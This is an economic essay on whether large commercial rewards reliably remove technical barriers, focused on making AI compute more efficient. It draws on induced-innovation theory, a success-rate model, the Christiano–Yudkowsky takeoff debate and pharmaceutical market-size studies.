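# Do commercial incentives reliably remove technical barriers? The case of making AI more efficient

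## The argument, and what more efficient AI is worth

A technical barrier is a problem that somebody must solve or work around before a technology can reach a given level of performance or cost. Examples include a battery too heavy for an airliner and a chip that overheats at the speed its designers want. Investors, engineers and forecasters often argue that industry will overcome such a barrier if doing so is worth billions of dollars. This argument matters for predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) because AI developers spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on compute, meaning the calculation needed to train and run AI systems and the chips that perform it. AI optimisation means getting the same AI performance from less compute, energy or money, through better chips, software or training methods. At the present scale of spending, even a slight gain would be worth a great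 deal of money, but that does not guarantee that anyone will achieve it.

The argument has four premises, and it fails if any one of them does:

1. Removing the barrier would bring a large reward.
2. Firms can see the reward.
3. The reward draws effort, in the form of money, researchers and equipment.
4. Effort removes the barrier.

What firms notice and where they invest depend on economics, but whether their effort removes a barrier also depends on nature and on what people already know. No amount of money would have bought a mobile phone in 1800. The reward that motivates a firm, its incentive, is the money it can expect to keep if it removes the barrier. This may be much less than the removal is worth to everyone else.

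### The case for inevitability

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a recent and very strong version of the argument in *The future of AI is already written*. They hold that humanity will develop much the same technologies in much the same order whatever anyone decides, because of "hard physical constraints combined with unavoidable economic incentives". They grant that bans and regulation can delay a technology, but deny that people can forgo one that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. They think AI that fully replaces human workers is such a technology.

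Barnett and colleagues draw their evidence from history. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert K. Merton, whom they quote, thought such multiple discoveries were the norm in science. They add that societies with no contact also develop similar technologies and institutions. When Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army. Their modern example is GPT-4, OpenAI's large language model. They infer from the revenue of the chip designer Nvidia that enough compute to train such a model first existed around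 2020; OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

The three have a stake in the conclusion. Fortune reported that they left Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, for their own company, Mechanize. It sells simulated workplaces in which AI laboratories train their models, and its stated long-term goal is to enable the automation of all valuable work. *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) put the market at $18 trillion a year in American wages and around $60 trillion worldwide. Those figures are total wages, which are a good deal more than any firm could expect to earn. The essay on inevitability ends with an invitation to apply for a job, so its conclusion also serves to recruit staff. None of this makes the argument wrong.

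A larger problem is that the examples measure how quickly people take an opportunity once it is feasible, not how long it takes to become feasible. Barnett and colleagues write that technologies tend to emerge soon after they become possible, and nearly all their evidence concerns that interval. For GPT-4, they count two years from 2020, when enough chips existed. That leaves out the decades chipmakers spent getting there, which were the barrier for anyone who wanted a GPT-4 in 1995. Hall and Héroult's independent discovery of the same process in 1886 is good evidence that it was feasible by then and that neither man was indispensable. But it doesn't show how long people had wanted cheap aluminium, or whether more money would have brought the date forward. The examples also suffer from selection bias, because a list of simultaneous inventions can't include problems that nobody has solved.

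The prerequisites are inventions too, and the whole sequence would run quickly if each followed quickly on the one before. But a single slow prerequisite delays everything that depends on it, and a collection of quick steps doesn't show how common slow ones are. The failed prohibitions that Barnett and colleagues cite (censorship of the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting machinery, American controls on encryption) have the same limitation, because they concern technologies that already worked.

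### Two lines of objection

Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, disputes even the claim of quick uptake. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never on carts, although they built wide, straight, paved roads. Greeks of the second century BC made a geared machine for astronomical calculation, and nobody made anything of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two millennia. One can always reply that the wheel and the concrete arrived eventually, but Drago objects that this makes the claim unfalsifiable. These cases refute a universal law of quick uptake, but they bear less on modern industry, because none of these societies had research laboratories or venture capitalists looking for neglected opportunities.

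Drago's more recent examples do more damage. Governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels, and its costs fell as production grew. So effort did remove a cost barrier, but the market reward had not been what called up the effort. He also argues that in AI money does not reliably turn into output, because so few people can advance the field. Meta, he reports, offered one researcher a billion dollars, met a refusal, and had to add a reported half billion. One might take this as proof that money wins in the end. From the industry's point of view, though, a researcher who moves from one firm to another adds nobody to the total. (Drago too has an interest: he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to keep individual workers competitive.)

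A different kind of objection concerns the premise that effort removes barriers. The journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang raise it in *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an article in The Gradient from around mid-2023. Their main point is that the hardest remaining problem limits economic growth. They imagine an economy that produces only essays and buildings, in which making writers a hundred times faster might merely double output. To reconstruct the arithmetic, suppose people want essays and buildings in fixed proportion and each takes half of all labour. After the improvement, the same bundle needs 0.5/100 + 0.5 = 0.505 of the former labour, so output can rise by a factor of 1/0.505, or about 1.98. Even infinitely fast writing would only raise the factor to 2.

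Economists call such inputs complements because a shortage of one limits what the other can do. The barrier that limits progress most at a given moment is the bottleneck, and removing it makes another barrier the bottleneck. The same reasoning applies to AI optimisation. If calculation makes up half the cost of running a model, improving calculation alone can at most halve that cost.

Ramani and Wang also warn that more resources may not help, but some of their examples have dated. They quoted forecasters who wrote that the field had "comprehensively failed" to make AI drivers despite massive effort. Waymo, the driverless taxi service of Google's parent company Alphabet, now operates in 15 US cities, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. Ramani and Wang also cited an estimate that another tenfold increase in training compute would take hundreds of billions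 of dollars of hardware and was "not practical"; the largest technology companies now invest such sums every year. Wang seems to have changed his view. In *AI's Reluctant Believer*, jdahl introduces an interview with him about a 2025 letter that sets out a "compute theory of everything". According to Erdscribe's summary, *2025 Letter*, he now thinks that human ingenuity has carried the growth of compute past each apparent plateau. The argument about complements still holds, though the forecasts about which problem would be impossible to overcome have held up less well.

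### Kinds of barrier, and senses of "reliably"

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for unlike things. It helps to sort barriers by what is missing.

| Kind of barrier | What is missing | What money buys | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering work | Skilled hours on a problem whose solution people broadly understand | The solution, fairly soon, if the staff exist | Rewriting software so that chips stand idle less often |
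| Production capacity | Factories, power supply, machines, trained workers | The capacity, after the time it takes to build | Finishing enough data centres |
| Missing knowledge | An idea or a scientific understanding that nobody yet has | More attempts, with no certain date | A training method that learns as much from far fewer examples |
| Physical limit | Nothing: the laws of nature rule the thing out | At best a way around | Signals between chips that outrun light |

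A shortage of production capacity can delay even a very rich buyer. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) notes that in October Microsoft cut its planned investment for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Missing knowledge and physical limits are harder to tell apart, since a problem that nobody can solve looks much like one that has no solution. Sorting barriers into these two kinds is useful only if it is done in advance, because calling whatever gave way "engineering" and whatever did not "physics" would make the argument true by definition.

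"Reliably" is no clearer. It may mean that the barrier is eventually removed. Barnett and colleagues' claim is easiest to defend in this sense, because they concede that there may be delays, but Drago calls this version unfalsifiable. It may also mean that the barrier is removed by a stated date, which is what an investor or a government usually needs to know. Self-driving cars show how much these two meanings can differ. Ramani and Wang cite a review of 31 predictions that industry insiders had made since 1960, and all 27 whose dates had passed were wrong. Where knowledge is missing, one can sensibly offer at most a success rate, meaning the chance that the barrier is removed in a given year if it hasn't been removed already.

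Removing a technical barrier can also cost more than it saves. An optimisation that saves a billion dollars but takes three billion of research to find is a technical success that loses money. Finally, "reliably" may mean that the barrier is removed by the expected route. Compute may well become cheaper even if the chip design a company has bet on fails, so a forecast of the cost of AI can be right even when every forecast about that design was wrong.

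### The reward in dollars

For AI, we can at least estimate the size of the reward. The usual starting point is capital expenditure, the money firms invest in lasting assets such as servers and buildings. In the spring of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital expenditure of roughly $725 billion for the year. After the third-quarter results in October, the range was $720–740 billion, both in Fitzgerald's table and in EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Amazon accounts for about $220 billion, Alphabet for $195–205 billion, Microsoft for $170 billion and Meta for $135–145 billion. Next year's figure will be higher. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* gives a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for the largest data-centre operators in 2027.

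The premise that firms see the reward is easy to support. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies invested $496.7 billion and their operations brought in $498 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a report on the Turkish site hisse.net. Their combined market value fell by nearly $900 billion after the October results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Meta told investors that it expects to make Muse, its AI agent, more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and that this will enable the product to be profitable once revenue has grown. Meta has not yet met this target.

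If annual spending is S and efficiency rises by a factor of g, the same work costs S/g, which saves S × (1 − 1/g). At S = $730 billion, the middle of the current range, a 1% gain (g = 1.01) saves about $7.2 billion a year and a twofold gain saves $365 billion. Google has already found some gains of around 1% with AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs.

These figures overstate spending on AI compute because they include other spending. Alphabet said about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking and the other 35% on data centres. Amazon spent $51.1 billion of its $78.7 billion on its cloud division, AWS, which also rents out a lot of computing unrelated to AI. The table uses Alphabet's 65% for all four firms and an illustrative assumption that AI accounts for half of the resulting amount.

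| Spending that the gain affects | 1% gain, per year | Twofold gain, per year |
|---|---|---|
| All capital expenditure: $730 billion | $7.2 billion | $365 billion |
| Servers and networking: about $475 billion | $4.7 billion | $237 billion |
| Half of servers and networking: about $237 billion | $2.3 billion | $119 billion |

The lowest row is probably too conservative. Software that gets more work out of each chip also saves on the building and power supply around it. It improves machines that are already running, whereas a better chip helps only those who buy it, and Alphabet's servers generally have useful lives of six years. The totals also leave out electricity bills and every other buyer of compute, including SpaceX, which planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua. So "billions of dollars a year for one per cent" is reasonably well supported.

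A further correction is that cheaper compute raises use. The price of output at GPT-4's level fell from $20 to $0.04 per million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) between late 2022 and December 2025, according to TBPN Digest (2026). This is a secondary source, so its figures are best treated as rough. Yet Alphabet's capital expenditure more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while the number of tokens its models process for customers through its programming interfaces more than quadrupled. Some of that growth came from better models rather than lower prices.

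The effect on total spending depends on the elasticity of use, ε, which is the percentage by which use rises when its cost falls by one per cent. If ε is constant, an efficiency gain of factor g multiplies spending by g^(ε − 1). A twofold gain would cut spending from $730 billion to about $516 billion if ε is 0.5, leave it unchanged if ε is 1, and raise it to more than $1 trillion if ε is 1.5.

When extra use keeps the bill from falling, users still benefit from the efficiency gain because they get more output. They choose the extra use because it is worth more to them than it costs. With ε = 1, the total benefit to users of a twofold gain is S × ln 2, or about $506 billion, compared with the $365 billion they would have saved by keeping their use the same. For a 1% gain, the difference between the total benefit and those savings is negligible.

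Copying weakens the incentive more than either of these corrections. The $7.2 billion is the value to all four firms together. For Alphabet, with some $200 billion of investment, a 1% gain comes to about $2 billion a year on the widest count and $640 million on the narrowest. The gain also gives a commercial advantage only until rivals match it, which can happen soon. Finanzen.at's *Meta Muse Ember* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Meta's smallest model, Muse Ember, reached the level of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on a standard index at about a third of the cost per task. A result like this can put pressure on Anthropic's prices even if Meta copied nothing. Once every firm has the same saving, competition can lead them to pass it on to customers. A supplier such as a chip designer can charge all four firms for an improvement, but only as long as nobody else sells an equivalent. Appropriability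 is the share of an invention's value that its inventor can capture. If that share is low enough, a gain worth billions to the industry may be worth a few hundred million to the firm deciding whether to look for it.

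## What economic theory says incentives can and cannot do

Economists have asked since at least the 1930s why inventors work on one problem rather than another. Their main answer, the theory of induced innovation, is that inventors work on whatever prices and market size make most profitable. The theory gives good reason to expect that a large reward will attract effort, but much less reason to expect that the effort will succeed.

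### From Hicks to directed technical change

The British economist John Hicks proposed the idea in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). As Acemoglu (2014) recounts in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, Hicks thought that a change in the relative prices of labour, capital and other inputs would spur invention "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". If wages rise faster than the price of machinery, for example, inventors look for ways to save labour.

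In *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), the American economist Jacob Schmookler argued that the size of the market also affects invention. He compared patents with investment in several American industries. Patents for railway equipment rose and fell with purchases of that equipment, usually after a delay, and he inferred that demand largely determines what inventors work on. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg objected in 1974 that people have wanted many things for centuries without getting them. The sick wanted cures for infections long before anyone knew about bacteria, so demand can't explain why the cures came when they did.

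Economists of the 1960s tried to turn Hicks's remark into equations. Charles Kennedy proposed in 1964 that, at any moment, an economy can make faster progress in saving labour only by making slower progress in saving capital. He assumed that firms choose the mix that cuts their current costs fastest, so research leans towards saving whichever input takes the larger share of costs. But firms care about profits over time, and economists who tried to add profits to the equations found no sensible solution. A firm that doubled its inputs and also improved its technology would more than double its output, which doesn't fit a perfectly competitive market. Around 1990, growth theorists avoided this problem by assuming that the inventor of a new machine is its only seller.

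In *Directed Technical Change* (2002), the economist Daron Acemoglu distinguishes two forces that influence which technologies are invented. The price effect favours inventions that save scarce inputs, because those inputs are expensive. The market size effect favours inventions that work with abundant inputs, because more people will buy them. The market size effect outweighs the price effect when one input can easily replace the other. In AI, both forces favour efficiency. Expensive chips encourage firms to get by with less compute, and the huge market for chips encourages designers to improve them.

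Commercial incentives can steer research toward the people who will pay for it rather than those who need it most. Acemoglu describes a model he built with Fabrizio Zilibotti in which poor countries copy the technology of rich ones without paying. Inventors earn nothing from the poor countries, so they design everything for the more skilled workforces of the rich ones, and the poor countries end up with machines that suit them badly.

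The theory also assumes that research effort always succeeds, which is the weakest step in the argument that incentives remove technical barriers. In Acemoglu's version, new machines appear in proportion to the research effort that goes into them. That simplification is reasonable for studying wages or growth, but it means the theory is not evidence that effort removes barriers.

### How much of the value inventors keep

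Kenneth Arrow explained in a 1962 paper why a market may produce too little research even when the research would succeed. An invention is largely information, which costs a lot to produce and very little to copy. It is also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge its worth without seeing it, and once they have seen it they have less reason to pay. Arrow added that an established monopolist has less to gain from a better process than a newcomer, because part of the monopolist's new profit replaces profit it was already making.

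Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, tried to measure how much of the gains from their inventions inventors keep. His model starts with a competitive industry that makes a product for $10 and sells it for $10. Suppose someone invents a way to make it for $9 and can keep 7% of the saving. The new price is $9.07, so the inventor earns seven cents on each unit and customers save 93. The inventor's share then shrinks as patents expire and rivals copy the invention or find other ways to achieve the same result. If it shrinks by 20% a year, the seven cents fall to about one after ten years.

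Both percentages are Nordhaus's central figures. He derived the 7% from how much profit margins rose when productivity grew faster in American businesses outside farming between 1948 and 2001. His data could not determine both numbers at once, so he assumed the 20%, based on how long firms keep renewing their patents. He concluded that innovators capture about 2.2% of the total value of innovation to society, with estimates from 1.3% to 3.3%. A later version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005), adds estimates for major industries and reaches the same conclusion.

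Nordhaus calculated that internet-era technology firms would have been worth an extra $5.8 trillion if they could keep half or more of the value they created, but only an extra $410 billion if they could keep 7%. Their shares actually rose by close to $5.8 trillion between 1995 and 2000.

The 2.2% counts only profits above the normal return on an investment of that risk. A firm that recovers its research costs plus that normal return counts as capturing nothing, even though it had reason enough to do the research. The figure is also an average over everything that raises productivity, including things nobody could own, such as better weather forecasts. Nordhaus notes that drug companies seem to keep a substantial fraction of the value of their products, while farming has improved very quickly without making farmers or equipment makers especially profitable.

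As a rough illustration, we can apply his central figures to the $7.2 billion a year that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would save from a 1% gain in efficiency. An outside inventor who sold them the improvement would keep about $500 million in the first year and about $1.7 billion in all, with later income discounted at 10% a year. A company that optimises its own computers is in a better position because it gets its share of the saving without selling anything, at least until competition forces its prices down. Arrow's problem is therefore milder when a few companies hold most AI compute than it would be if thousands of small users did.

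### A model of the success rate

A simple model shows how the size of the reward and the difficulty of the problem combine. Let R be the research effort a firm puts into a barrier each year, and h the success rate:

h = a·R^β

Here *a* is technical opportunity, meaning how much effort can achieve given present knowledge and the laws of nature. If the goal is impossible, *a* is zero. The exponent β, between 0 and 1, is the return to effort. Doubling the effort raises the success rate by 41% if β is 0.5, but by only 15% if β is 0.2.

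Let V be the reward the firm can keep and c the cost of a unit of effort. The firm's expected gain per year is V·a·R^β − cR. It adds effort until the last unit brings in only what it costs, which happens when

β·a·V·R^(β − 1) = c, or R = (β·a·V/c)^(1/(1 − β)).

Putting this effort back into the first formula gives the success rate that the reward calls forth:

h = a^(1/(1 − β)) · (β·V/c)^(β/(1 − β)).

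So the elasticity of the success rate with respect to the reward is β/(1 − β). If β is 0.5, a 1% larger reward raises the success rate by 1%. If β is 0.2, it raises it by 0.25%. The elasticity with respect to opportunity is larger, 1/(1 − β), because better opportunity makes each hour of work achieve more, which leads the firm to pay for more hours. With β at 0.2, a 1% improvement in opportunity raises the success rate five times as much as a 1% larger reward, so a discovery in basic science can speed up an industry's technical progress more than a boom in its market.

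Suppose a barrier has a success rate of 5% a year and the reward for removing it rises tenfold. The rate, h, applies continuously, so the chance of success within t years is 1 − e^(−ht).

| Case | Research effort | Success rate per year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1 | 5% | 39% |
| Ten times the reward, β = 0.5 | 100 | 50% | 99% |
| Ten times the reward, β = 0.2 | 18 | 8.9% | 59% |
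| Any reward, a = 0 | None, if the firm knows | 0% | 0% |

With the higher return to effort, the larger reward makes a doubtful prospect nearly certain, but with the lower one, the ten-year chance of success rises by only 20 percentage points, even though the firm does 18 times as much research. Someone who knows only that the reward has grown tenfold can't tell which of the last three rows applies. Economists can estimate the elasticity from markets that suddenly grew, but the estimate is an average over many barriers, and the barrier that matters to a forecaster may be far from average.

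The model treats the firm as if it could collect V repeatedly, but success ends the search. A firm that expects to succeed within a couple of years anyway therefore gains only a little interest by collecting V sooner. At a discount rate of 10% a year, correcting for this lowers the success rate in the second row from 50% to about 27% and the ten-year chance of success from 99% to 93%. A firm that fears a rival will succeed first has more reason to hurry. The model also treats removing a barrier as all or nothing, though a partial solution is often worth selling, and it assumes that the firm knows V, *a* and β. Real firms have to guess these values, so they sometimes spend money on barriers that can't be removed and neglect ones that could be removed easily.

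Technical opportunity also changes over time. It grows when other people make discoveries and shrinks as the easy ideas run out. It can also grow through use. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1969 that practice improves the technique a firm already uses and similar ones, but does little for very different ones. If they are right, heavy spending on one kind of chip, for example, would improve that kind but leave a radically different design about as far from practical use as before.

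### What a long failure tells us

Since nobody observes *a* directly, people have to infer it from how research is going. Suppose engineers think there is an 80% chance that a barrier is removable and that, if it is, good funding will remove it at a rate of 10% a year. Twenty years then go by without success. If the barrier is removable, the probability of such a run of failure is e^(−2), or about 13.5%; if it isn't, failure was certain. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the barrier is removable is now

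(0.80 × 0.135) / (0.80 × 0.135 + 0.20) = 0.35.

The forecast falls with it, from a 51% chance of success within ten years at the start to a 22% chance for the next ten years after twenty years of failure. It could still be reasonable to keep paying for the research if the reward were big enough. But anyone who still quotes 51% because the reward is as large as ever is ignoring most of the evidence from those twenty years.

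This result depends heavily on funding, because failure is weak evidence when few people have tried to solve the problem. If hardly anyone had been working on it, so that a removable barrier had only a 2% chance of falling each year, the same twenty years would have lowered the 80% only to 73%. The calculation also groups together all barriers that aren't removable at 10% a year. A barrier with a 1% chance of falling each year is removable in principle, but after twenty years it looks almost the same as an impossible one, and the difference matters little to an investor.

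### Other ways the argument can break

Low appropriability reduces V in the model. If a firm can keep only 7% of what success is worth to everyone, its success rate falls to 7% of what it would be if the firm kept the full value when β = 0.5, and to about half when β = 0.2. Weak patents and quick copying therefore reduce the success rate most where research is most productive.

Competition can offset some of that damage. Suppose many firms compete for a reward that goes entirely to the winner, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total research. Firms will keep joining until their expected winnings barely cover their costs. At β = 0.5, they end up doing four times as much research as a single firm would choose, which doubles the success rate. Much of the extra research is duplication, because laboratories don't publish their failed experiments and others repeat them.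 The barrier falls sooner, but the firms together can spend nearly as much as the reward is worth.

A shortage of researchers also weakens the response to a larger reward. In the example above, a tenfold reward at β = 0.5 draws a hundred times the effort, which is plausible if five people work on the problem but absurd if most living specialists already do. If the number of researchers can't grow at all, the success rate stays at 5% and the extra money goes into salaries. Meta's reported billion-dollar offer to one researcher looks like an example of this. In an intermediate case, suppose pay has to rise by 1% to attract 1% more researchers. The tenfold reward then raises pay and effort by about 4.6 times each, and the ten-year chance of success reaches 66% instead of 99%. The shortage eases as universities train more specialists, but rarely within the period that a market forecast covers.

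Finally, customers pay for a result, and a firm may find a cheaper way to deliver it than removing the barrier, which may then stand for decades. By Hicks's reasoning, when an input becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it, and making it cheap again is only one of their options. If a chip maker can't raise how fast data reaches its processors, programmers may rearrange their calculations so that less data has to move. Suppose this gives customers 80% of what they wanted. The reward for removing the original barrier is then a fifth of what it was, and at β = 0.5 the chance of removing it within ten years falls from 39% to about 10%.

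### Do heavily funded fields advance smoothly?

The model treats the removal of a barrier as a single event with a random date. Much of industry seems to work differently, in that costs fall by a similar percentage each year. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research the dangers of advanced AI, debated in 2021 whether AI would follow that pattern. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises the debate. Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it ever doubled within one year, but he put the chance of a faster transition at about one in three. Yudkowsky thought AI could go from modest economic importance to overwhelming power with little in between.

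Christiano's best argument is economic. When an improvement is worth a lot of money, many people look for it, and the more people have looked, the fewer large, easy gains they are likely to have missed. New technologies also tend to start out worse than the ones they replace. By the time a new one catches up, firms have invested heavily in it and outsiders have had years to see it coming. He grants that jumps do happen, but mostly where few people were trying. One example is AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Individuals and small teams had written the earlier Go programs, so performance leapt when a large laboratory took up the problem. Christiano guessed that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend, which is a big exception even for a thinly funded field.

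Yudkowsky replies that an industry can invest billions in the approach everyone considers promising while the decisive invention lies elsewhere. In 1903 the world spent a great deal on transport, but almost none of it went to the kind of work the Wright brothers were doing. He adds that steadily improving a design can abruptly change what it does. In a nuclear reactor, neutrons cause fissions that release more neutrons. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 others, the reaction dies away; with 1.001, it grows. After ten thousand generations, the first reaction has shrunk to about one part in 22,000 of its original strength and the second has grown about 22,000-fold, although the two averages differ by only a fifth of one per cent.

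His favourite example is the human brain. Apes gradually became smarter for millions of years with little effect on the world, and then one lineage developed language, mathematics and spacecraft. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science, so it could leave a large and easy improvement unused. Companies do select for usefulness and would have made such an improvement early. Alexander compares the ape to a firm that has brilliant products but no salespeople, and sells millions as soon as it hires some. I find the reply persuasive about evolution, but it doesn't address the Wright brothers, who worked at a time when many people were looking for profit.

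Both positions are hard to test. The first depends on whether a field was crowded, which depends on where one draws the field's boundary. In 1903, flight as a whole had plenty of investment, in balloons and airships, but powered aeroplanes had little. After any surprise, one can redraw the boundary so that the winning approach lay in a neglected field. Yudkowsky's view yields few predictions that anyone could check beforehand, as Christiano complained, because a decisive idea that nobody has noticed could be anywhere. Researchers have tried to settle how common jumps are by counting them in the history of technology.

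The success-rate model suggests that Christiano and Yudkowsky may both be right, but about different barriers. If progress comes from many independent small improvements, chance largely cancels out. A field that averages 100 successes a year will usually have between 80 and 120. If progress depends on one large idea that arrives on average once a year, 37% of years will bring nothing. Gains of about 1% in how well software uses its chips are the first kind of progress, and an unknown training method that needs far fewer examples is the second. More money makes the first kind faster and smoother, as long as enough untried improvements remain. When those run short, *a* falls, and the curve can flatten while spending is still rising. Christiano and Yudkowsky, who were arguing about how suddenly AI would take off, gave that possibility little attention.

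## How innovation responded when markets grew

Economists have tried to measure how much more innovation a larger reward brings, because it can't be worked out from theory. Comparing large markets with small ones doesn't work, because a good product creates its own market. Schmookler found that patents for railway equipment followed purchases of it, but railways may have bought more equipment because it had improved. Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues (2025) explain another problem in *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation*. A class of drugs with better scientific opportunities will have both more new drugs and higher revenue, so anyone who compared it with a harder class would wrongly attribute the extra drugs to the revenue. Following a whole industry over time has the same weakness, since a breakthrough in laboratory methods may coincide with rising demand.

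Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which an outside change enlarges a market without directly changing the science. They usually report an elasticity, which here means the percentage change in the number of inventions when the market grows by 1 percent. Many of the best studies concern drugs, because regulators record every new product, companies can aim research at particular diseases, and demand depends partly on people's ages and insurance, which research hardly affects.

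### Three estimates for new drugs

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the ageing of the American baby-boom generation. People under 30 are the main users of antibiotics, for example, while people between 30 and 60 are the main users of antivirals. As the baby boomers grew older, the markets for drugs that young people take declined and the markets for drugs that middle-aged people take grew. For each of 33 categories of drug, Acemoglu and Linn calculated a potential market size:

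M_ct = Σ_a u_ca · i_at

Here i_at is the total income of age group *a* in period *t*, and u_ca is the share of that income that the group spends on drugs in category *c*. The shares come from a household survey of 1996–1998 and are held fixed, so a popular new drug could not increase the measured size of its own market.

Acemoglu and Linn then counted the drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1970 and 2000. A 1% larger potential market was associated with 3.8% more new drugs, excluding generics (copies of drugs whose patents have expired), and with 3.5% more drugs containing an active ingredient new to the American market. In their 2003 working paper, they had reported 4–6% for all new drugs, including generics.

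The estimates changed little after allowing for public research funding or earlier trends in approvals, but they were less robust to other checks. The main estimate gives more weight to categories on which people spend more. With equal weights, the 3.8% estimate for non-generic drugs falls to 1.8% (standard error 1.6). Leaving out antibiotics lowers it to 1.7% (standard error 2.0), and neither result is clearly different from zero.

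A change in American law made it possible to test the effect of a more sudden increase in demand. Medicare, the federal health insurance for elderly and disabled people, used to cover few drugs except those that doctors gave in their offices or in hospitals. A 2003 law created Medicare Part D, which has subsidised other prescription drugs since January 2006. The law also barred the government from negotiating prices, so manufacturers could expect to sell more drugs and to get higher prices for some of them.

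Blume-Kohout and Sood studied how pharmaceutical research responded to Medicare Part D in *Market Size and Innovation* (2013) and an earlier working paper, *The Impact of Medicare Part D on Pharmaceutical R&D* (2008). In the working paper, they sorted drugs in development into 27 categories and estimated what share of each category's prescriptions went to Medicare patients. They tested whether categories with a high share departed further from their earlier trends after 2003. In a category with the average share, 42%, the number of drugs entering clinical trials was 40% above the earlier trend. Medicare already covered many cancer drugs, and the increase was smaller for them, as one would expect if the new coverage was the cause.

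The published article, excerpted in Healthcare Economist's *How reimbursement affects innovation*, adds results for later years. By 2008–2010, the number of drugs entering the first phase of human trials was a little over 50% above trend. Approvals rose from 2008, with an elasticity of about 2.8.

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found a much weaker response. They counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with a new active ingredient, and compared the counts with expected revenue. Because a successful drug itself raises revenue, they used national incomes and worldwide deaths from the relevant diseases to isolate the part of revenue that new drugs don't affect.

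Their elasticity was 0.23. On average, a market needs $2.5 billion of additional revenue to support one more new chemical entity. An elasticity of 0.23 also means that an extra drug takes about 1/0.23, or 4.3, times as much revenue as the average drug. (Drug companies gain from high estimates, which strengthen the case against price controls. In their 2011 draft, Dubois and colleagues thank Pfizer for supporting an associated research centre, yet their estimate is the lowest of the three.)

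### Why the estimates differ so much

If an elasticity ε stays constant, a market ten times larger multiplies the number of inventions by 10^ε. The table shows this multiplier for the three studies, two other figures from Acemoglu and Linn, and the range that Filson and colleagues consider reasonable.

| Source | What the estimate relates | Elasticity | Effect of a tenfold market |
|---|---|---|---|
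| Acemoglu and Linn | Potential market and non-generic drugs, comparing categories | 3.82 | 6,600 times as many |
| Acemoglu and Linn, adjusted | Actual use and non-generic drugs, comparing categories | 0.94 | 8.7 times |
| Acemoglu and Linn, no correction for shared changes | Potential market and non-generic drugs | 0.22 | 1.7 times |
| Blume-Kohout and Sood | Market size after Part D and drug approvals | 2.8 | 630 times |
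| Dubois and colleagues | Expected revenue and new chemical entities | 0.23 | 1.7 times |
| Filson and colleagues | US revenue and drug innovation in the long run | 0.25–1.5 | 1.8–32 times |

The largest figures are impossible. In Acemoglu and Linn's data, the FDA approved about 11 non-generic drugs per category every five years, and 6,600 times that is more than 70,000. An elasticity describes changes of roughly the size observed, and none of these studies observed anything like a tenfold increase. For Part D, the coefficient behind the 2.8 implies about 36% more approvals in a category with the average Medicare share, which suggests that the market had grown by only about 13% (36 divided by 2.8).

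Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure a market. Acemoglu and Linn estimate the effect of a 1% increase in the potential market, but actual use of the drugs rose by about 4.06% for each such increase between 1980 and 2000. Dividing 3.82 by 4.06 gives 0.94, so the number of new drugs grew almost in proportion to actual use, as their theoretical model predicts. This adjustment is rough because the 4.06 has a standard error of 1.60. Even if the 3.82 were exact, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 4.

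The studies also differ in whether they measure a shift of research between diseases or an increase in the total. Suppose two categories produce ten drugs each, then a company moves a team from one to the other, so that they produce nine and eleven. Comparing the categories shows a clear response to the market, although the total is still 20. Acemoglu and Linn's main method compares categories in this way, because it removes whatever affected all categories in the same period. Without that correction, their elasticity falls from 3.82 to 0.22 for non-generic drugs and is 0.41 for drugs with new active ingredients. They warn that other changes over the same years account for at least part of the difference.

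Part D seems to have shifted research in this way too. Blume-Kohout and Sood found significantly fewer late-stage trials after 2003 than expected from earlier trends in categories where Medicare's share was 20% or less. Research spending at the 108 companies they followed, adjusted for inflation, barely grew between 2003 and 2005.

A drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to go from research to approval, so most drugs approved soon after 2008 must have been in development before Congress passed the law. A larger reward can bring drugs already in development to market quickly, but approvals can't continue at the same rate once companies have used up that supply. By contrast, companies can predict population ageing decades ahead. Acemoglu and Linn infer that drug research responds to expected changes in demand 10 to 20 years in advance.

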